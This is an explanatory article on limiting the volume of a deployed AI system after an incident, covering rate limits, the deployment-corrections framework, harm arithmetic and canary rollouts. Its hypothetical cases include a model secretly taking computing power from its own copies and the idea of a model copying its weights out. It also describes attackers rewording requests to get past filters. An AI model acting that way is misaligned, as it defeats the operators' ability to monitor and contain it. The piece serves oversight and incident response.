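# Throttling deployment volume as a response to AI incidents

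## What it means to throttle an AI deployment

In August 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, to halve its San Francisco fleet while officials investigated a series of incidents. Cruise continued service but agreed to operate no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night (Mission Local, 2023).

Throttling means reducing the use of a deployed system while keeping it in service. Operators and regulators can throttle a system after an incident, meaning an event in which it caused harm or nearly did. They usually do this with a volume cap, a numerical limit on queries, users, applications, vehicles or units in service. A volume cap reduces exposure, which is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, such as miles driven or queries answered. It does not fix the fault, so if a fleet of cars is halved, the remaining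 cars still run the same software.

Throttling falls between two more familiar responses, patching and withdrawal. A patch fixes the fault while everyone goes on using the system as before. Withdrawal, the more severe response, takes the system out of service for everyone, temporarily or permanently. For example, California's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the immediate suspension of the company's driverless permits in October 2023. Scope restrictions also fall between patching and withdrawal, but they limit what a system may do, where, or for whom, rather than how much it is used. This ranking by severity is loose, since a cap that cuts the number of users from a million to a hundred is harsher than most scope restrictions.

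The case for a middle option rests on the drawbacks of patching and withdrawal. Patching takes time, and the operator may not yet know what to patch. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and advises having a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment. Withdrawal is quick but hurts people who depend on the system. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. They expect companies to be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of applications call every minute.

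### Where an operator can limit volume

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model, on machines it controls. Users never hold a copy. They type into the company's app, or their software sends requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The company's system checks the account credentials sent with each request, counts the request against the account's limits, and either returns an error or passes the request to a version of the model that it selects. The model produces the answer as a string of tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word).

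The most common control is a limit on requests or tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* allows a customer that has bought $5 of credit to send the company's Astra model up to 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute, and a customer that has bought $500 to send up to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also sets a monthly spending cap, from $500 on the Start tier to $200,000 on the Scale tier. A customer that reaches the cap loses access until the next month unless Anthropic raises it.

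An operator can also limit messages per user, but this is harder to do through an API. OpenAI sets its limits by organisation and project, so an app with a million users may count as one customer. The company advises developers to set limits for individual users and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds them. The operator can also close sign-ups to limit the number of accounts, or refuse new applications built on the model.

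Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by repeatedly calling themselves and other software, need their own control because a single instruction can set off hundreds of requests. Anthropic allows each organisation 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and related objects on its managed service. This limits how fast a customer can start agents but doesn't directly limit how many run in parallel. When a new version of a model is the suspected cause of an incident, the operator can send it a small share of traffic and leave the rest on the old version. The planned form of this is called a staged rollout, in which engineers release a change to a growing share of users, with checks between steps.

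A per-account cap reduces total use only to the extent that accounts would otherwise exceed it. Suppose account *i* would send *d<sub>i</sub>* requests a minute without a cap, and every account has the same cap, *c*. Total volume is then the sum of min(*d<sub>i</sub>*, *c*) over all accounts. If 990 accounts send 10 requests a minute each and ten accounts send 4,000 each, the total is 49,900. Cutting the cap from 4,000 to 2,000 lowers the total to 29,900, a fall of 40% that comes entirely from the ten heavy accounts. If the harm came from ordinary conversations on the other 990 accounts, the cap would not reduce it. New accounts can also offset the reduction, including accounts that one person opens to get around the limit. California's cap on Cruise avoided both problems because it applied to the whole fleet.

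Two technical details further weaken the link between a rate limit and exposure. OpenAI's software kits automatically resend eligible requests that a limit has blocked, after a delay, so a per-minute cap may only postpone some of the traffic. Anthropic's input limits mostly exclude cached text, which is stored from an earlier request. In the company's example, a customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can process ten million if 80% of them come from the cache. Excluding cached text makes sense for managing computing load, but it makes the limit a poor measure of how many opportunities for harm arise.

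Commercial usage limits exist largely to manage load. OpenAI says its limits prevent abuse, share access fairly and protect its servers. Anthropic cites misuse and capacity. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds published limits at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and lists their current purposes as billing, abuse prevention and capacity allocation. OpenAI's limits rise automatically as a customer buys more credit. A cap is therefore not evidence that anyone has judged a model dangerous, or that the model is safe at that volume. The limits do show that operators already have the machinery to throttle. As Ansari points out, an operator can change the computing available to users by changing a quota, without building anything new.

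### The deployment-corrections framework

The idea of using these controls as a planned response to danger goes back to O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They were concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, and with catastrophic risks that testing before release had missed or that arose later, for instance when users found ways to make a released model more capable. They use "deployment correction" to mean a restriction that a developer places on a released model in response to danger, and they sort the options into five families. They acknowledge that their list draws heavily on an appendix to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues published earlier in 2023.

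| Family | Examples | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User-based restrictions | Blocking known abusers; an allowlist of users who keep access when others lose it | Who may use the model |
| 2. Access frequency limits | Caps on calls, prompts, end users or applications | How much use takes place |
| 3. Capability or feature restrictions | Shorter memory for each conversation, output filters, no fine-tuning, less autonomy | What the model can do in one use |
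| 4. Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower versions of the model, limits on tools | What people may use it for |
| 5. Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, destruction of the model, a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it | Whether anyone can use it |

Throttling in the strict sense is the second family of limits. Limit 2a caps the rate at which a model can issue function calls, and limit 2b caps the rate at which users can submit prompts. Limit 2c caps the total number of end users, and limit 2d caps the total number of applications that developers can build on the model. Function calls are instructions to outside software, so 2a is the limit closest to what an agent does in the world. It constrains an agent that issues thousands of calls from one prompt, which 2b would hardly do. The paper has no separate entry for the number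 of agents running at once.

O'Brien and colleagues place these tools in a four-stage process that they adapted from the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong and chooses triggers, the observations that start a restriction. It decides who has the authority to act. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot afford an interruption, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and reserves the right to restrict service in its contracts.
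- **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff test the released model, watch its inputs and outputs, follow news and user reports, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
- **Execution.** The developer first contains the incident and then repairs the cause. Throttling belongs to containment.
- **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, restores service and reviews what it missed. The authors warn that contracts promising a minimum of uptime could push a company to bring a dangerous model back too soon, and suggest exceptions for such cases.

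### Three invented incidents

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the process, and throttling is the main response in one of them. After a long period of safe use, "Company A" raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send to its model. The old limit had forced agents built on the model to stop several minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes these agents practical, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. Separately, a global network of agents turns out to be gathering trade secrets about US computer chips, and nobody knows who is directing it.

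The company's security team brings back a limit on prompts per hour. It exempts customers already on an allowlist, such as emergency services and energy firms that use the model for narrow purposes, and contacts other safety-critical customers to arrange fallbacks. It also informs government agencies and other developers. Over several months, the company identifies the culprits, adds further restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the limit.

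The details of the case favour throttling. The extra volume made the agents usable, so removing it disables them. The company cannot block all the offenders because it has not yet identified them all, and the limit keeps the problem from growing while it does so. But the case description does not include the level of the restored limit or the test the company applied before lifting it, and an attacker with many accounts might stay under a limit that applied to each account separately.

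In the second case, a company rejects partial measures and withdraws its model, "Model C". People have used a leaked rival model to write attacks that defeat Model C's filters, and it has begun to give out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access for allowlisted customers but decides against it, since the attackers could break into those accounts and continue. Reducing the number of dangerous answers would help little, because one answer of that kind could be enough to cause a disaster.

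The third case uses a drastic cut as a step towards shutdown. "Model D" starts giving answers unrelated to users' requests, at first to about 15% of them and an hour later to about 30%. When users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a small allowlist of essential customers. People see only a tenth of the faulty answers, because software receives the rest, so the rule can trigger only when the true fault rate is near 30%. The cut reduces the number of people affected, but the allowlisted customers still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. By studying these answers, the security team works out that something has hijacked the requests, and shuts the model down. It learns afterwards that the model itself was responsible, because one copy had been taking computing power from the others.

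These are stories, and the paper reports no test of its tools on a real model. Later work has mostly repeated the list or asked for what it lacks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, restates the five families and adds that developers can combine them and need thresholds and continuous monitoring to support them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adopts the taxonomy but observes that O'Brien and colleagues treated the tools as a matter of company organisation, and that every family still raises open questions of technical feasibility. Some of the language has reached company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one that recommends "reducing access to a model reactively when misuse is detected" and removal from the market as a last resort.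 The reviewers wanted to know precisely what would trigger a pause or removal.

### Volume, scope and capability

Operators often combine a volume cap with other restrictions, and the effects are easy to confuse. Measures differ in whether they change the number of occasions for harm or what can happen on each occasion. An output filter makes each conversation less dangerous without reducing the number of conversations, while a cap on users reduces the number without making each one safer. Some measures do both. An allowlist restricts who has access and, if it is short, also removes most of the traffic. Resetting a session after a set number of prompts resembles a volume limit but isn't one, because the user can start a new session at once. O'Brien and colleagues class it as a capability restriction because its purpose is to clear the model's earlier context.

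The distinction matters for choosing a remedy and for judging whether it worked. The paper suggests filters against dangerous biological or chemical designs, and frequency limits against harms that build up with output, such as mass-produced misinformation. If a company caps its users and adds a filter on the same day, a later fall in incidents does not by itself show which measure caused it.

### Why throttling fails once the weights are public

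Every control described so far depends on requests passing through machines that the operator controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief leaks them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot count its queries, refuse its users or switch it off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. Ansari reaches the same conclusion about models on personal computers, which share no monitoring system. The problem is milder when a developer gives the weights to a business partner, but the developer can still restrict the partner's users only if the contract obliges the partner to cooperate.

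Some control remains over large operations. Most AI models that serve many people run in data centres belonging to cloud companies, and O'Brien and colleagues propose that these companies help trace a harmful deployment and shut it down. Investigators would first have to find the right host, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be difficult in some cases. Even then, this method shuts down only one deployment at a time, and no one can halve the use of a public model across all its copies.

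## How harm changes when volume is cut

When an operator does control access to a model, the benefit of a cut depends on how harm varies with use. In the simplest account, expected harm is the product of exposure, failure rate and severity. If people use a system *n* times, each use has a probability *p* of ending in failure, and the average failure does damage *s*, then:

expected harm = *n* × *p* × *s*

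A volume cap changes only the volume, *n*, so halving it halves the expected harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for chatbot conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. It reports severe potential for such distortion in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. A cap that halved use at random would prevent about 38,000 of them.

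After an incident, an operator may care more about whether the same thing will happen again at all. A single use passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*. If uses are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*np*</sup>

The approximation is close when *p* is small. The chance of at least one failure differs from the expected number of failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

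### A worked example

Suppose a system fails once in 100 million queries and answers 50 million queries a day. In a week it answers 350 million, so *np* is 3.5 at full volume.

| Volume kept | Expected failures in a week | Chance of at least one in a week | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 | 97% | 2 days |
| Half | 1.75 | 83% | 4 days |
| A tenth | 0.35 | 30% | 20 days |
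| A hundredth | 0.035 | 3% | 200 days |

Halving the volume prevents half of the expected failures but barely changes the chance of a recurrence. The operator would have to cut use to about 3% of its normal level to bring the weekly chance below 10%. For a failure that is already unlikely at full volume, however, halving the volume also roughly halves the chance that it happens. If the expected number of failures at full volume (*np*) were 0.01, that chance would fall from about 1% to about 0.5%.

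The chance of a recurrence depends as much on time as on volume. At a tenth of normal use, it is 30% after one week and 65% after three. A cap therefore mostly gives developers time to make a repair, and if the repair is slow, the cut must be deeper to limit the risk. A deep cut also slows the collection of evidence that the repair has worked, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

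The worked example assumes that the operator knows the failure rate, but operators seldom know it for rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate such rates before release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate they measured after release. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a deceptive use of the browser tool and later measured 35.2. They also warn that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million, which is still ten times as often as the failure in the worked example.

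*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to extrapolate from small tests to the worst outputs at deployment scale. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that draws a refusal in a test may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 queries will usually include something close to the worst query in a thousand, but a deployment with a million queries will also include something close to the worst in a million, which is more likely to draw a harmful answer.

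The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, *q*, of each test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *q*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity.
4. Extend the line to the rarity expected at deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. They assume that the shape here is the Gumbel distribution, which produces a straight line.

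The same line gives a rough estimate of what a cap would do. It implies that the worst elicitation probability among *n* queries, *Q*, follows −log *Q* = *C* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *C* and *k* come from the fit. In an invented case, *k* is 0.3 and the worst query at full volume has a 50% chance of drawing a harmful answer. At a tenth of the volume, the worst query's chance would fall only by half, to about 25%, and at a hundredth it would fall to about 6%.

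For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They applied the Gumbel method to between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on four Claude models. Because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

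They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output, using the recurrence formula but giving each query its own probability. This chance could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous. Forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. Forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where those for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5.

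These tests cover at most a thousandfold increase in volume, and they assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the method to live traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. An operator could use that estimate to decide how low a cap must be.

Later work has improved the measurements and cast some doubt on the extrapolation. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer directly, instead of using a fixed sentence. They sample from a deliberately corrupted copy of the model and reweight the results to match the original, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that the probability of extreme behaviour, such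 as runaway output, varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that estimates of how quickly severe outcomes become rare can easily produce false findings. With errors this large, a forecast could help in choosing between halving use and cutting it to a hundredth, but could hardly help in choosing between a 40% cut and a 50% cut.

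### Which users lose access

A single failure rate hides large differences between users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out that two people running the same software can face different chances of failure because one of them more often enters the inputs that trigger a fault. Expected harm is therefore the sum of *n<sub>i</sub>* × *p<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>i</sub>* over groups of users, and the effect of a cut depends on which groups lose access.

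Software development made up about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. Fewer than 1% of these software conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An operator that turned away every programmer would therefore lose about 40% of its volume but prevent few of these harms. If the incident involved malicious code, however, programmers might be the right group to restrict.

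Harm can also come from a tiny number of accounts. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Form Without Function* (2026) traced 20.5% of toxic, manipulative or malicious content to ten of 30,528 authors. Blocking those ten would remove about as much harmful content as blocking a random fifth of all accounts would on average. The random cut would block some 6,000 authors and might still miss the worst offenders.

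### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker can resend a blocked query the next day, but the basic formula assumes that blocked queries are never resent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a cap allows *c* attempts a day on each of *k* accounts, the average wait for a success is 1/(*pck*) days. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *c* is 100, an attacker with one account waits 100 days on average, and an attacker with 50 accounts waits two.

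Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request can eliminate most of the attempts an attacker would otherwise need. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the best of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker with that wording needs about five attempts, which almost any usable cap on requests would allow.

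Real offenders can be persistent too. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that a small number of users on the gaming platform produced most of the harmful messages and kept getting around its filters. A cap on queries mainly reduces the number of attempts, so it may leave other parts of the threat untouched. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks risk down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Its tentative estimates suggest that AI increases all four, with none dominating.

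### Copies that fail together

The recurrence formula also assumes that uses fail independently. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given week of an event that makes every running copy fail. Cutting 1,000 copies to 500 halves the number that fail, but the chance of a mass failure is still 10%. The San Francisco blackout described in a later section caused this kind of failure when it stalled many driverless cars at once.

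A cap can still be worthwhile here, because the damage may depend on how many copies fail at the same moment. If 500 cars stall at once, they can block ambulances, whereas five would be a nuisance. Halving the fleet could then reduce the harm by more than half.

Using several different models gives limited protection because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

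### Long tasks and the unit of exposure

A query is a reasonable unit of exposure for a chatbot, but it works badly for agents, whose tasks can last anywhere from seconds to hours. Zhao notes that the unit for a reliability claim might have to be tasks, conversations, tokens or hours, depending on the service.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes measure how long a human would need. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under this model, a cap that halves the number of tasks doesn't change the expected number of failure points if the remaining tasks become twice as long.

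The constant rate now looks doubtful, because Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard seems to fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counters that mixing easy and hard tasks could also produce this pattern, and that only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations. Many task failures also cause no harm beyond wasted time. Even so, a cap on working hours would track an agent's exposure more closely than a cap on the number of tasks.

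### Users who go elsewhere

People who lose access to one system may move to another that may be less safe, an effect called displacement. If a cap blocks *N* uses of a system with failure rate *p*, and a share *d* of them moves to a system with failure rate *p*′, the cap prevents *N* × (*p* − *dp*′) failures overall. If half of the blocked uses move to a system that fails twice as often, the cap prevents no failures overall.

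Differences between models can be far larger than that. Among the open-weight models tested in *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), the expected number of errors graded catastrophic ranged from about 3,000 to about 63,000 per million queries. A cap on the best of these models would lose its benefit if about one in 20 of the users it turned away switched to the worst.

Customers can often move their requests to another supplier easily. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on the marketplace OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of business teams changed model provider in a year, but that companies tend to add new suppliers while keeping the old ones. Such companies already have another supplier to use when one imposes a cap.

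Some users will try to keep using a restricted service. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Italian searches for "VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location, rose significantly after the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, then fell back when the ban ended. The searches do not show how many people got around the ban, and a national ban is harsher than a cap on volume. But they suggest that the restricted service's traffic figures alone will overstate the fall in use.

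### Harms that rise faster or slower than use

Some harms are not proportional to use. If harm is proportional to *n*<sup>*g*</sup>, where *n* is the amount of use, halving *n* leaves half of the harm when *g* is 1, a quarter when *g* is 2, and about 71% when *g* is 0.5.

Harm may grow faster than use when many institutions rely on the same model. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan to the law. A more accurate algorithm can improve decisions when one decision-maker adopts it, yet lower the overall quality of decisions when everyone does, because they all make the same mistakes. Limiting how many courts or employers use one model could then reduce harm by a larger proportion than it reduces use. This result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how harm grows with use for a frontier model.

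The effect of a volume cut on emotional dependence is harder to predict. In a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found greater dependence among people who used a chatbot for longer each day. Participants chose how long to use it, so longer use may have been a result of dependence as well as a cause. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness among users of companion chatbots, only an indirect one through problematic use. Two caps that cut total traffic equally could therefore affect dependence differently. Closing sign-ups reduces the number of people who might become dependent, while a limit on daily messages mainly affects people who already use the chatbot heavily.

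### When to cut and when to withdraw

If benefits and harms are both proportional to use, a partial cut is never the best choice. Suppose each use brings a benefit *b* and an expected harm *ps*. The net value of *n* uses is *n* × (*b* − *ps*), so the operator should run the system at full volume if *b* is larger than *ps* and stop it if *b* is smaller. Anyone arguing for throttling has to explain why the situation is more complicated than this.

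There are good reasons to cut volume proportionately when failures are frequent, individually tolerable and roughly proportional to use. Such failures include routine factual errors, spam, mass-produced misinformation and agents overloading other people's websites. An allowlist can protect the most important uses during the cut. In the first days after an incident, the failure rate is uncertain and it may be too early to choose between full volume and none. Full withdrawal can also do measurable harm, as *Beyond Code* estimates that the Italian ban immediately reduced the productivity of the software developers it studied by 8.7%.

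The case for withdrawal is strongest when rare disasters account for most of the expected harm. For example, a system might cause 1,000 minor failures a week, each doing one unit of harm, and have a one-in-1,000 weekly chance of a disaster that does ten million units. The disaster contributes 10,000 units of expected harm a week, ten times as much as all the minor failures together. Halving use cuts the total from 11,000 to 5,500 but leaves a one-in-2,000 chance of disaster every week. The choice between throttling and withdrawal then depends on whether that remaining chance is acceptable.

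This category includes usable instructions for a biological weapon and a model copying its own weights to an outside server. One success may be enough to cause serious harm, and an attacker who knows the flaw can trigger it under almost any cap. Until a repair is ready, withdrawing the model is safer than limiting its volume, unless a scope restriction can reliably remove the dangerous capability. A very short allowlist is defensible only if the flaw needs a malicious user to trigger it and the operator trusts the people on the list and, unlike the developer of Model C, also trusts the security of their accounts.

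## Staged software rollouts and what a small rollout can prove

Once a developer has a repair, the operator must decide how many users should receive it and when to restore full service. Software companies face a similar decision whenever they change a live service, and they usually release the change in stages. Their experience is the best-documented evidence of how much an operator can learn from a small share of normal traffic.

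### How a canary release works

Engineers call the first stage of such a rollout a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Send a small share of live traffic to the new version (the canary) and keep the rest on the old version (the control).
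2. Choose a few metrics, such as the share of requests that fail, and set a limit on how far the canary may depart from the control.
3. Compare the two groups while both are running.
4. If the canary exceeds the limit, pause the rollout and return its traffic to the old version, or alert an engineer.
5. If it stays within the limit, send it a larger share and repeat the comparison.

In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. That protects users but makes the fault easy to miss, because an overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise. The monitoring system therefore has to count errors separately for each version.

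The control group matters because traffic changes constantly for reasons unrelated to the new version. Google advises against replacing the old version all at once and comparing the service before and after, since engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend. An operator that caps an AI system and gives the repaired model to all remaining users can make only this weaker before-and-after comparison. The obvious control after an incident is the faulty version, which the operator may not want to keep in service, but a version from before the fault could serve as the control instead.

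Comparing a canary with a control group can also give false reassurance, because a fault that both versions share would pass. According to an article in ACM Queue (2018), Google's automated canary service checks only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. A canary for a repaired AI model therefore needs an absolute limit on harm as well as a comparison with the control.

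Small stages can miss some faults. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a strict volume cap could hide them until the operator lifted the cap. Short stages can also miss faults. Google recommends running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to finish one piece of work, which for an AI agent might be many hours.

The two main app stores offer simpler versions of the same process. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a fixed seven-day schedule in which 1% of users with automatic updates receive the new version on the first day, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Developers can pause the rollout any number of times, for up to 30 days in total, and the schedule resumes where it stopped. Anyone can still download the new version manually, so the early percentages are not strict caps. If a developer withdraws the app and later reinstates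 it, every user can get the new version immediately.

On Google Play, the developer chooses what percentage of users receive an update and raises it manually. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* explains that halting a rollout stops new users from receiving the update but leaves it on the devices that already have it. The operator of a hosted AI model has more control because it can switch every user back to the old version at once.

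Little public evidence exists on how many incidents canary releases prevent. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its own services. This self-reported figure implies that the other three quarters would still happen.

### How quickly to expand

LinkedIn's *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) is one of the more detailed studies of how to move from a small stage to a large one. It found that the company's staff chose more than 300 different sequences of stages in one year. An average experiment took four stages of about six days each, and staff spent almost as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%.

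Xu and colleagues argue that a small stage is for limiting damage and a 50% stage is for measuring as precisely as possible. If a share *q* of users receives the new version, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). At 5% it is about five times as large as at 50%, and at 1% about 25 times. Staff should therefore move on from 5% as soon as the risk looks tolerable rather than wait there for a precise result.

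They define the risk of expanding to a share *q* of users as the size of the change in a metric, times the proportion of users the feature affects, times *q*. The last two factors each have a minimum value, so a very bad change counts as risky even if it reaches few people. Each day, a statistical test compares this risk with a limit that the metric's owner sets. The result is a recommendation to expand, stop or wait for more data. The possible stages are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

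An evaluation of the method replayed 484 past experiments that had run at 50% of traffic for at least a week to simulate smaller stages. At 5%, the algorithm approved 58% of the experiments after one day, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of these approvals. In a replay of the whole process, 71% of experiments reached 50% of traffic in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The algorithm stopped the other 29% as too risky. Because the replay compared the algorithm's early recommendations with its own later ones, it does not show how many harmful changes the method would miss.

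LinkedIn also chose settings that favour speed. It tolerates up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back an acceptable one, because it has other systems that catch bad changes quickly. If the test is still inconclusive after seven days, the algorithm recommends expanding the rollout. An operator recovering from a serious AI incident would probably want the opposite default, keeping the cap until the evidence supports lifting it.

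### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Engineers want to check a canary continuously to stop a bad release early, but repeated checks raise the false alarm rate of ordinary statistical tests. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if engineers run it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance, because each further check gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call the usual p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when people monitor them continuously and act on what they see.

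Repeatedly checking a rollout with a standard statistical test can produce many false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a simulation at Netflix that generated two streams of data with no real difference between them and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. In 100 runs, two standard tests with a nominal 5% error rate gave 64 and 57 false alarms. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, gave none.

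Statisticians often explain sequential tests with a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the claim is true, the odds never favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Engineers can therefore check the gambler's money after every observation and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

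Suppose a canary receives 5% of traffic. If both versions have the same error rate, each error has a 5% chance of coming from the canary, even if traffic rises and falls during the day. If the canary's error rate is ten times as high, about 34.5% of errors will come from it. A gambler who bets on the higher rate multiplies their money by 6.9 (34.5% divided by 5%) whenever an error comes from the canary, and by 0.69 whenever one comes from the control. Two canary errors among the first four errors are enough to turn $1 into more than $20. Lindon and Malek developed sequential tests for such error counts, including when traffic varies over time.

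Netflix used its sequential tests on real releases. One test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the delay before a video starts. Another detected a fall in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two selected cases at a company with enormous traffic, but they show that sequential tests can let a company stop a common fault almost immediately.

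Continuous checking gives a wider margin of error at any given moment than a single planned check. With the formulas that Lindon and colleagues use, the margin is about twice as wide after 10,000 observations. Matching the precision of the single check would take roughly four times as much data.

The same problem affects decisions to restore service. If an operator checks every day whether a repaired model looks safe and lifts the cap on the first good result, that result will sometimes be due to chance.

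### The rule of three

Netflix found its faults within seconds because they were common. A rare failure usually won't occur during a canary, so the operator has to work out how much reassurance its absence gives.

If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent uses all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3. After *n* uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, *n* uses would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

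To show that a model fails less than once in 100 million queries, an operator needs 300 million queries without a failure. For a system that normally answers 50 million queries a day, the wait depends on the cap:

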